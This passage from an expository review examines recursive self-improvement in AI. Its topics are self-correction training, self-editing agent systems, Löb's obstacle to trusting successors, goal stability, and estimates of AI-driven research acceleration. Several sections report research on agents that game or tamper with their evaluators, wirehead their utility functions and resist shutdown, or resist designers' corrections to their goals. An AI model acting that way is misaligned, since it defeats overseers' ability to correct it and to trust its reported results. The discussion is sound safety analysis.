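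This is good evidence that newer models can recover from faulty reasoning, though they may notice errors planted by a researcher more easily than their own. When a model corrects an error silently, someone reading the log would see a mistake that never affected the answer. A system that based its edits on such logs could waste effort repairing a harmless step.

### Training a model to revise

Researchers have also trained models to correct themselves. One early method is RISE, which Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive Introspection*, developed for maths problems:

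1. The model makes several attempts at a problem. After each one, a fixed message tells it that the answer is wrong and asks it to "introspect" and correct it.
2. For each attempt, the researchers obtain a better one. They either ask a stronger model or take the best of 16 new attempts by the same model, using an answer key to identify the best.
3. The model trains on these attempts, giving more weight to the better ones.
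4. The process repeats with the updated model.

In the main test, the model had no answer key. It made five attempts in a row, each responding to the ones before, and its final answer was the most common of the five. The researchers compared this with the most common answer from five independent attempts. This comparison also shows whether seeing its earlier work helps the model.

| Model, and source of the better attempts | One attempt | Five independent attempts | Five successive revisions |
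|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, stronger model | 37.3% | 51.0% | 55.0% |
| Mistral 7B, stronger model | 35.3% | 50.6% | 59.2% |
| Mistral 7B, the model itself | 36.8% | 44.4% | 39.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, the model itself | 65.6% | 80.7% | 73.8% |

Models trained with a stronger model as teacher did better by revising their answers than by starting afresh. Ordinary training on the stronger model's answers didn't have this effect, so the training procedure mattered as well as the teacher. When the models learned only from their own attempts, revising still beat a single attempt but did worse than five independent ones. Qu and colleagues ran only one round of this self-taught version and expected further rounds to help.

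The model learns to produce useful alternatives, and the vote chooses among them. Despite its name, the method doesn't train introspection in the sense of reporting on internal states. The model doesn't even need to detect its mistakes, because it always receives a message that its answer is wrong, even when the answer is right. Training also depends on an outside test, since the answer key determines which attempts the model should learn from.

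### Why a loop stalls when a system judges itself

A system could do without the answer key by judging its own attempts and training on the ones it approves. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define how much a model can gain from this. The model answers each question many times, judges every answer, and discards the ones it considers wrong. The generation-verification gap is then

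gap = accuracy of the answers it keeps − accuracy of all its answers

Suppose the geometry agent writes 100 answers and 60 are right. It keeps 50 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones, so 71% of the kept answers are right, a gap of 11 points over its original accuracy. If training makes the agent answer the way it does in the kept answers, its accuracy will rise to about 71%. If it had kept 30 right answers and 20 wrong ones, only 60% of the kept answers would be right, and training on them would not raise its accuracy. With a perfect answer key, it would keep only the 60 right answers, for a gap of 40 points.

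The agent can therefore improve even if it judges poorly, as long as it approves a larger share of its right answers than of its wrong ones. In the example, it approves 83% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. If those rates stayed the same, a second round would raise its accuracy from 71% to about 81%.

But the rates will probably change. Most of the wrong answers the agent accepts have faults it can't detect, as when a tidy solution considers only one figure. Training on these answers makes the agent produce more like them. After a few rounds, it approves nearly everything it writes, including its mistakes, so its judgement no longer helps it improve.

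Song and colleagues found that the gap fell to about zero within a few rounds, at a similar rate in models of different ability. The models' answers also became less varied. The smallest models they tested had no useful gap to begin with, even though they answered some questions correctly. As a share of the possible improvement, the gap grew with the computing used in a model's original training, provided the model judged its answers in a suitable way.

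The researchers also had some models judge other models' answers. The gap was larger when the judge was stronger and smaller when the answering model was stronger, which helps explain why fixed loops become less effective as models improve. Most models gained nothing on questions that required recalling facts, probably because a model can't recognise a fact it hasn't learned. This fits the results on logic puzzles, where a model could check an answer it would have struggled to find.

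A loop that has stalled in this way won't restart with more rounds of self-judgement. It needs information that the model's own judgement can't supply, such as the result of running a program or an answer key.

### The limit of a fixed score

Outside tests have a limit too, because a system selected on a fixed score can raise that score without getting better at what the score is supposed to measure. Song and colleagues warn that changes in the format or length of a model's answers can make training look more successful than it was. They therefore prefer to measure the gap directly rather than compare scores before and after training.

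The experiments in *Mendel Gödel Machine* show why it is useful to test agents on tasks that did not guide their search. The Huxley-Gödel agent gained 27 points on the Polyglot exercises used in its search. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which involve larger software projects, its score fell from 16.7% to 13.3%. This two-task drop could be chance, but there is no sign that the Polyglot gain carried over. The agent from the full Mendel system improved to 26.7% on those tasks.

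*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) proposes an agent that keeps a record of its abilities and limitations and uses it to suggest changes. A separate evaluator, which the agent cannot edit, tests the changes on hidden tasks and decides whether to accept them. The paper reports no experiments, but there is a reason to separate suggesting changes from testing them. If only one in five of the agent's diagnoses is right, they can still save many trials, provided a reliable test rejects the wrong ones. Without the test, an agent that acted on every such diagnosis would usually change the wrong thing.

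## What it takes to go beyond the original design

An agent that cannot touch its own evaluator can change how it works but not what counts as success. Whether it can still improve itself beyond what its designers built depends on what "beyond" means. It could mean that the system:

- gets results that its designers did not foresee
- uses methods that they did not write
- pursues goals, or applies standards of success, that they did not set.

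Unforeseen results are common, and a system can produce them without modifying itself. A chess program that searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions can beat the people who wrote it. They could not have predicted all its moves unless they played as well as it does. But they wrote the search and the scoring, and the program's goal is still to win. AlphaZero, a 2017 program that learned chess by playing against itself, went some way beyond its designers' methods, because nobody wrote down how it should judge a position. But its learning algorithm stayed fixed, as Zhang and colleagues point out in *Hyperagents*.

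An agent that rewrites its own code can go further by adding new methods that nobody asked for. Some hyperagents that were given the task of predicting conference decisions wrote a library of reusable prompt templates and a check for predictions that favoured one answer too heavily. Some of these methods are themselves ways of making improvements. But people still chose the task and decided how to score the predictions.

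*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical chess-playing agent that edits its own goal. The agent enters its moves as text, and a bug lets it also enter a command that changes its utility function, the formula it uses to judge outcomes. It replaces the formula with one that always returns 1, so it now rates every position as perfect. The agent has a goal that its designers did not set, but it has found no new way to play chess and no longer has any reason to play well.

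The original claim, that a system will improve itself beyond what its designers built, is mostly about methods. Unforeseen results are too easy to get, and a new goal need not be an improvement by any standard but the system's own.

### What existing systems can edit

In the table below, the evaluation is the procedure that produces a score, and the objective is the aim of raising it.

| System | What it can change | Model weights | Tasks | Evaluation | Choice of parents | Objective |
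|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines | Its own code | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Hyperagents | Its own code, including the meta agent | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed, except in one trial | Fixed |
| Hierarchical Self-Improvement | Its scaffold and the strategy for rewriting it | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Editable | Fixed |
| SEAL | The text and some settings it trains on | Change | Fixed | Fixed | Not used | Fixed |
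| Absolute Zero | The puzzles it trains on | Change | Editable within set types | Fixed | Not used | Fixed |

Every system can change something important, but none can change its evaluation or objective. Zhang and colleagues did not let hyperagents change either, for safety, to stop them gaming the evaluation, and to keep runs comparable. A hyperagent also cannot give itself more rounds, and each round has a time limit. Within those limits, it can rewrite its prompts, tools, memory and error handling, and change how often it calls the language model.

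Gaming is a realistic worry, since one EURISKO heuristic assigned itself credit for every valuable conjecture. An agent with full access to its evaluator could game it even more easily, by making it return full marks.

### An editable rule for choosing parents

In a preliminary trial, Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which is normally fixed, as they could any other code. The rule started as random selection. In each round, the newest agent in the archive chose the parents using the rule in its own code. The researchers ran this version five times and compared it with one that always chose at random and one that used their own handmade rule.

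| Rule for choosing parents | Average test score in paper review and robot design |
|---|---|
| Starting agent, before any search | 0.030 |
| Random | 0.428 |
| Random at first, then editable | 0.491 |
| Handmade | 0.532 |

None of the differences between the three rules was statistically significant, so the trial does not show that editing the rule helped. The agents did write sensible rules. Within a few rounds, every run had produced a version of the upper confidence bound method, which adds a bonus to the scores of agents with few offspring:

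bonus = *w* × √(ln(*N* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1))

Here *N* is the total number of offspring from all agents, *n* is the number from this agent, and *w* sets how much exploration matters. Suppose *w* is 0.1 and *N* is 100. An agent that scores 0.60 and has 24 offspring gets a bonus of about 0.04, for a total of 0.64. A second agent that scores 0.50 and has no offspring gets a bonus of about 0.21, for a total of 0.71, so the system tries the second agent first.

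Later versions added bonuses for diversity and for recent agents, and some increased exploration when scores stopped changing. Zhang and colleagues think this complexity made the rules too sensitive to work reliably. Another possible reason is that the search had no direct test of whether a rule was good, because a selection rule affects which agents come later but not the score of the agent that contains it.

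### The regress of meta-levels

Any fixed part can hold a system back. If the geometry agent's procedure for editing itself reads only one failed attempt at a time, it may never detect a fault that shows up only across several attempts. The designers could add a second procedure to improve the first, but it would have faults of its own. However many levels they add, the top one is still fixed, so its faults still limit the system.

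In Zhou's *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, self-modification stops at a chosen level. The model can rewrite its strategy for editing the scaffold, but the code that runs this step comes from a template that the system cannot change. Zhou designed it this way to keep what is being improved separate from the procedure that improves it, and to prevent unrestricted self-reference.

Hyperagents instead use self-reference to end the regress. The meta agent can rewrite its own editing procedure, so it doesn't need another level above it. Programmers do something similar when they use a text editor to change its source code. The archive makes self-modification less risky because an agent that damages its ability to edit does not replace the earlier versions.

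But self-reference does not end a similar regress for evaluation. Suppose the geometry agent proposes to replace its answer key with a new marking scheme. Judging the new scheme by the old answer key keeps the old standard in place. Judging it by its own criteria would pass any scheme that scores full marks on its own criteria. Using a third scheme to choose between them raises the same question about the third. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that every real system has some fixed boundary, such as its hardware, operating environment or objective. They describe hyperagents as moving this boundary outward and hope to move it further.

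### Why being able to write any program is not enough

Hyperagents are written in Python, which is Turing-complete, meaning that a Python program can carry out any computation a computer can, given enough time and memory. Because a hyperagent can edit all its own code, Zhang and colleagues say it has the potential to build "any computable machine".

An agent that could write a given program won't necessarily find it. There are about 10¹⁹⁸ ways to fill a 100-character line of code with the characters on a standard keyboard, and most experiments with hyperagents lasted between 50 and 200 rounds. What the agent finds therefore depends almost entirely on which few edits the language model suggests. The model tends to suggest edits like those that people have already written, such as the textbook selection rule in the trial. Its training makes the search practical, but may also steer the search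 away from methods that nobody has thought of.

An agent must also recognise a better program, but Wang and colleagues found that an agent's coding score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be. Gains from extra attempts can also be mistaken for gains from better design. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution*, which Zhou cites, found that automatically improved scaffolds may do no better than using more computing on each task, and that they can fit their practice tasks too closely.

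In Zhou's experiments, progress depended heavily on the frozen model. In two simple puzzle games, the best scaffolds scored 0.98 and 1.00 out of 1 on tasks not used in the search. In NetHack, the system made no progress, although it could edit just as much code. A scaffold could in principle contain a program that trains a better model, but the search would have to find that program, and the training would take far more computing than these experiments allow.

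Hyperagents stopped improving within a few hundred rounds. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the fixed tasks and evaluation may be responsible, and propose letting both change along with the agents. That might keep the search going, but somebody would still have to decide which changes to them count as improvements.

### Why it is hard to prove a successor trustworthy

Evaluating a new version is especially difficult when it is more capable than the old one. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that an agent that is part of its environment can use only models that fit inside that environment, and must also reason about itself. Such an agent cannot simulate everything that a larger or cleverer successor would do. Traditional models of rational action leave out these limits because they treat an agent as separate from its environment and able to model every detail of it.

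Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have worked on this problem for more than a decade. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff argued that any solution must allow for an agent that cannot predict its successor's actions. They called this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The agent must base its trust on something more general, such as knowing that its successor acts only on valid proofs. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares discuss how a self-improving agent could reason reliably about its future versions. They consider this part of making sure that an intelligence explosion serves human interests.

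Trust based on proof runs into a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let *T* be a formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let *P* be any statement in its language. Löb's theorem is:

If *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true", then *T* proves *P*.

The statement inside the quotation marks means only that a proof of *P* can be relied on. According to the theorem, *T* can prove this statement only when it can also prove *P* itself. Take *P* to be "0 = 1". If *T* could prove that its proofs of "0 = 1" were reliable, it could prove that 0 = 1, and would be inconsistent. A consistent theory of this kind therefore cannot prove, in general, that whatever it proves is true.

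Now imagine a version of the geometry agent that takes an action only if *T* proves that the action is safe. It is considering a faster successor that would follow the same rule, with the same theory:

1. The agent cannot list everything the successor will do, so it needs a general argument that the successor's actions will be safe.
2. It can prove that the successor will take an action only if *T* proves the action safe.
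3. To conclude that the action really is safe, it also needs to prove that if *T* proves an action safe, then the action is safe.
4. By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove this only for actions that it already proves safe.
5. The agent would therefore have to check the successor's possible actions one by one, which is exactly what it cannot do.

The agent can still approve a successor that relies on a weaker theory. Let *T*₁ be *T* with an extra axiom stating that whatever *T* proves is true, let *T*₂ add the same kind of axiom about *T*₁, and let *T*₃ add one about *T*₂. An agent that starts with *T*₃ can approve a successor that uses *T*₂, which can approve one that uses *T*₁, which can approve one that uses *T*. The sequence ends there, after three rewrites. Each version may run faster than the one before, but it can prove less.

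### Proposed ways round the problem

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle. One, which they considered only a partial solution, uses an endless sequence of theories, each of which can prove that the next is trustworthy, so the agent never reaches the weakest one. An agent can also trust its successors too much. If it has to press a button once and is certain that a later version will do so, it can leave the job to that version. But if every later version reasons the same way, none of them ever presses it.

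People can also do some of the verification from outside the system. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that a system should accept only modifications that come with proofs, so that proofs about the whole system remain possible. If the proof checker never changes, the people responsible for the system can establish that the checker is reliable by using stronger assumptions than the system does. The drawback is that the checker becomes another fixed part.

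The most common reply is that agents don't need proof. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, observed in 2013 that Löb's obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents would trust their successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches proofs that some of these agents would, under strong assumptions. The agents in the paper follow updateless decision theory, meaning they take the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation they were in.

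The simplest proof concerns an agent that chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. The proof assumes that the agent's results depend only on its behaviour, not on how it thinks. For any plan that involves self-modification, there is then another plan that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never has a reason to *prefer* modifying itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes every decision in advance and never has to trust a later version of itself.

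An agent that makes its decisions one at a time is more realistic, but it may fail to coordinate with itself. In one of their examples, somebody asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, and asks again. The agent earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for pressing one of each. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red now and miss the $10. Such an agent would have a reason to change how it makes decisions.

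Demski and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind also has no reason to prefer self-modification if its situation involves no such coordination problems. The proof also assumes that each self-modification can change only one response, and that the agent can estimate the value of its best future action as accurately as if it already knew what the action was. They compare this last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

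These results show that an ideal agent would have no reason to abandon its way of making decisions, which matters if safeguards are part of it. They don't address whether the agent could improve itself. Real agents have limited computing power, so they do have reasons to modify themselves, for example to find good actions faster. Demski and colleagues expect the more realistic proofs they hope for to be "still woefully unrealistic".

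The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors avoid Löb's theorem by testing new versions instead of proving anything about them. A test measures performance on particular tasks, so the agent doesn't need to prove that all its successor's reasoning is sound. But tests can miss rare faults. If a rewrite causes a serious failure on one task in 1,000, a random sample of 200 tasks will miss it about 82% of the time. The risk also accumulates with each rewrite. If each rewrite that passes has an independent 1% chance of a hidden serious fault, an agent that adopts 100 of them has a 63% chance of adopting at least one faulty rewrite.

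Relying on testing may be acceptable for a coding agent that runs in isolation, where people can go back to an earlier version. Testing is much less reassuring when a single failure could be irreversible or when the change is permanent. Demski and colleagues note that an agent can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change within a finite time. Löb's theorem therefore limits how certain a system can be that its next version is safe, but it does not prevent self-improvement in general.

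### Whether an agent would change its own goals

In 2008, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently intelligent systems will tend to protect their goals. An agent that wants to win at chess is more likely to win future games if its future versions also want to win, so it has a reason not to change that goal. The same argument applies to almost any other goal.

Everitt and colleagues show that the argument works only if the agent judges the future in a particular way. Suppose their chess-playing agent gets 1 point for a win and 0 for anything else, and wins 60% of its games. It can keep its goal, or it can enter the command that makes its utility function always return 1, after which it will play carelessly and win only 5% of its games. The agent gives each game 90% of the weight of the one before, so all its future games together count as much as 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 games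 at full weight.

| How the agent judges the two options | Keep the goal | Replace the goal |
|---|---|---|
| By the goal it will have in the future | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 1 × 10 = 10 |
| By its present goal, assuming that it will play as it does now | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
| By its present goal, allowing for how it will actually play | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 |

Everitt and colleagues call an agent "hedonistic" if it judges plans by the goal it will have in the future. Such an agent replaces its goal with one that gives everything the highest score, because no other plan can score higher. In the worst case, its only remaining aim is to survive so that it keeps getting that score, and it might be hard to stop.

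An "ignorant" agent judges its options by its present goal but doesn't foresee that modifying itself will change its behaviour. Modifying itself therefore looks as good to it as not doing so, and it may damage itself by accident. Only the "realistic" agent, which uses its present goal and predicts its future behaviour correctly, has a reason to leave the goal alone.

The paper proves this for all realistic agents that start with an optimal way of acting. A self-modification that would make such an agent act worse in any situation that could arise would lower its expected utility, so the agent will not make it. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up a calculation. Designers therefore don't have to penalise self-modification, and such a penalty would also have discouraged useful changes.

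The proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do, which a real agent often won't. It covers changes to the utility function but not to the information that goes into it. A realistic agent might keep its goal of earning points for wins and still tamper with the chess program so that it reports a win after every game. The proof also doesn't apply directly to agents built on language models, because these don't choose their actions by maximising an explicit utility function.

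For agents that do fit the assumptions, the result conflicts with part of the original claim. Better self-knowledge may help an agent find methods that its designers did not write, but the more accurately it predicts the effects of changing its goal, the less reason it has to change that goal. It may still adopt new standards that serve the old goal. For example, nobody gave the hyperagents their check for one-sided predictions, which was useful because such predictions lowered their scores.

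A stable goal is only as good as the designers' original choice. If they specified the goal badly and later try to correct it, a realistic agent has a reason to resist, because the correction would make things worse as judged by its current goal. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar problem with agents meant to learn their goals from people. If learning would change its utility function, a realistic agent will want to modify itself so that it stops learning.

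## Whether self-improvement compounds

Premise 6 is that a system's changes also improve the process of making changes, so that gains compound. Good wrote in 1965 that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. His conclusion follows only if designers improve faster than new ideas get harder to find, because each improvement produces a better designer but also uses up one of the easier ideas.

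### Speed against difficulty

Suppose each doubling of an AI system's capability multiplies the speed of research by *s*, because the better system helps with the research. Suppose it also multiplies the work needed for the next doubling by *d*, because the easier improvements have gone. Then

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × *d* ÷ *s*

Progress speeds up if *s* is greater than *d* and slows down if *s* is smaller. The table shows both cases for a first doubling that takes 12 months.

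| | *s* = 1.6, *d* = 1.3 | *s* = 1.3, *d* = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in time from one doubling to the next | 19% less | 23% more |
| Second doubling | 9.8 months | 14.8 months |
| Third doubling | 7.9 months | 18.2 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.9 months | 6.5 years |
| All ten doublings | 4.7 years | 30 years |

With *s* at 1.6 and *d* at 1.3, the doubling times never add up to more than 64 months, however many doublings there are. Taken literally, this means that capability becomes infinite in just over five years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "intelligence explosion" for this kind of growth, where capability becomes infinite in a finite time. A real system would run short of something it needs long before then, and *s* or *d* would change.

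With the numbers swapped, the system still improves itself recursively, because any *s* above 1 means that each version speeds up the research behind the next. But progress slows, because it accelerates only if *s* is above *d*.

Adding staff and computers can make it hard to tell whether self-improvement is compounding. If they raise a company's research speed by a further 23% with each doubling, progress in the slowing case will look steady. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a ratio that plays the same role as *s* ÷ *d*, and shows that progress can be rapid while the ratio is below 1. The ratio can also pass 1 before anyone notices progress accelerating.

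People often disagree about which of these conditions "recursive self-improvement" refers to. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, employs two of the economics paper's authors. In a July note about the paper, METR (2026) found that some people use the term whenever a model's abilities contribute to the next model, while others require faster-than-exponential growth or full autonomy. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI speeds up its own progress without any growth in staff, computers or other outside inputs.

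### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, a machine-learning researcher then at Google, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that further improvements will always become hard enough to offset gains in intelligence. He denied that intelligence can be increased in isolation, because a person's abilities depend on their body, upbringing, and civilisation's tools and knowledge as well as their brain. A better brain in the same surroundings would therefore soon reach the limits those surroundings impose.

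Chollet's main evidence was science, which already improves itself by producing better instruments, computers and methods. Chollet estimated that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the half-century before, although far more people were working on it.

In *A Reply to Francois Chollet on Intelligence Explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky accepted that surroundings matter. But he argued that differences between brains also matter a great deal, since a chimpanzee raised among people does not become a scientist. He also pointed out that the world economy has grown exponentially rather than linearly. Science is only weak self-improvement under a distinction he had drawn earlier.

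The growth of the economy is weak evidence against Chollet's view, since the numbers of workers and machines grew too. Economists who have tried to account for such inputs tend to support him. According to research cited by Cunningham and colleagues, steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. Studies of software and AI algorithms have similar results when they exclude the help AI gives researchers.

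This is good evidence that *d* is well above 1. It is much weaker evidence about *s*, because improved wheat cannot help with wheat research. AI research is unusual because its product can do some of the research, and only measurements of AI development can show how much difference that makes.

### Computers, data and other bottlenecks

Research on AI needs experiments as well as ideas. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with six spent thinking and programming and four spent waiting for experiments to run. If AI does the thinking and programming ten times faster, the project takes 4.6 weeks, so research is 2.2 times as fast. If AI then becomes ten times faster again, the project still takes just over four weeks, so research speeds up by only another 13% and *s* falls towards 1.

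Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked whether more research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. For instance, a better researcher might choose three informative experiments where a worse one would run thirty. Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. This question matters because experiments use so much computing power. By one estimate they cite, only about 10% of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and most of the rest went to experiments.

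Some new algorithms also help much only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a design reduces the computing needed for a small run by about 10%, but makes training four times as efficient when the run is 100,000 times larger. If a company's training runs stopped growing, it would get less from such ideas than its past record suggests. Davidson thinks the effect is small, because AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and training runs do not grow much in that time.

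Data could be a bottleneck too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of publicly known methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs. If the same holds for large models, an AI that invents better model designs would speed up the smaller source of progress. To speed up the larger one, it would need to get good at finding, filtering and creating data.

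Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of training much more than others, so progress could speed up briefly and then slow down. If code uses 50% of a chip's capacity, improving the code can at most double its speed. Similarly, if a process that AI cannot improve accounts for half the cost of training, removing the other half would only double efficiency.

Revenue can loosen these limits, because better models earn more money, which pays for more chips and data. This is also a feedback loop, but it would be slower than one that runs through software alone, because building data centres and winning customers takes time.

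### An estimate of the loop's strength

Cunningham and colleagues combined existing estimates into a rough test of whether AI progress already sustains its own acceleration. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale. Their condition is that the product of three quantities must be greater than 1:

1. **The return to research.** Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, meaning that the same result takes a third of the computing. Research effort has also roughly tripled each year. The return is the ratio of the two growth rates, which is 1.
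2. **The effect of capability on research.** This is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point, and it is the least certain of the three.
3. **The effect of algorithms on capability.** In past models, ECI rose by about 6.5 points for each unit of growth in the logarithm of computing power, or 4.5 points per doubling. The researchers assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more computing.

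The condition then holds if one more ECI point raises research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. To test this, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early in 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that it made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, well below the required 15%.

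In the simple model, if twice the research effort finds improvements twice as fast, doubling the efficiency of algorithms makes research about 1.5 times as fast but doubles the work needed for the next doubling. Each doubling would then take about a third longer than the last, unless the company added staff or computers.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The fourfold gain is probably too high, and a gain on people's own tasks raises total research effort by less, since experiments also contribute to it. But the gain may have been uneven. If the last eight points produced all of it, each added 19%, which is above the threshold. The threshold also depends on how fast algorithms are improving. The paper lists one estimate of tenfold a year for the whole training process, rather than threefold. With that figure and nothing else changed, the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would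 exceed it.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably too weak now but getting stronger. METR's note adds that no proposed bottleneck has overwhelming evidence behind it, so a long and rapid acceleration remains possible.

The loop also needs only the narrow capabilities useful for AI research, which the paper distinguishes from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI could keep improving at tasks with checkable answers, including much of the work of improving algorithms, without its progress on messier work accelerating. Premise 6 could therefore be true even if premise 5, on transfer to other domains, is largely false.

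### What Anthropic has measured

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, contains some of the most detailed figures from inside a leading AI company. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

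Anthropic says eight times as much code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that it still implies coding agents more than doubled researchers' output, if the new code is as good and concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. In a March poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent said the model Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers more generally, and their median estimates ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much valuable work. There are some reasons to think even these estimates were too high.

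Faster engineering speeds up AI development as a whole by a smaller factor. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineering 1.6 times as fast makes overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only one part of the labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress. Code review is already a bottleneck of this kind at Anthropic, because Claude now writes code faster than people can review it.

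Anthropic also gives every new model the same code for training a small AI system, which the model must make as fast as possible without failing the correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so this result is not a reason to expect a 52-fold gain in real training. Comparing the models with each other and with people is more informative, but people had already chosen the task's goal and how to score it.

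Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic's researchers found 129 moments in real work sessions when a person had followed an unhelpful direction. They showed models the session up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the person had made the better choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

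However, the people had chosen badly in all those cases. In 127 other cases where the person's next step was strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is still some evidence that the models' judgement is improving, but it doesn't show that they choose better than researchers in general. That depends on how often researchers choose badly.

Agents did better on a whole project when somebody else had defined it. The project studied how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Claude agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method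 did not work as well on full-sized models.

### Whether progress has sped up

METR tried to measure the effect on progress directly. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. The team compared the growth of the company's version of the ECI since October 2025 with its growth over the previous year and a half.

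METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gave 1.4. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

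METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

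Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that releasing it could help other developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the missing material includes METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Both are needed to estimate *s* and *d*.

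The result also depends on whether unreleased models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there was a single jump and otherwise no change of pace. That argument no longer works when recent internal models are included.

The change of pace may instead have come from reasoning models, which are trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced such models. Nobody credited coding agents for that, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's progress sped up by about the same factor, but not until late 2025, so perhaps it got the same benefit later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*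 (2026) lends some support to this explanation, since it attributes an acceleration on three of four measures to reasoning models.

METR accepts that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but attributes the present pace mostly to AI. The ratio of 1.4 for all developers fits either explanation. If other companies had already switched to reasoning models, including them would raise the earlier rate and lower the ratio. Including them would also lower the ratio if AI was helping Anthropic more than its competitors.

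Even if METR is right about the cause, a doubled pace does not show that *s* exceeds *d*. Suppose scores used to rise by 10 points a year and now rise by 19. If AI tools gave research a one-time boost, scores will keep rising by 19 points a year, or by fewer as improvements get harder. If the gains compound, scores might rise by 19 points this year, 25 the next and 33 the year after. One year of noisy results cannot distinguish between the two cases. Researchers would need to know how much each new model adds to research output while staff and computing stay the same. Cunningham and colleagues have asked AI companies to publish figures that would help.

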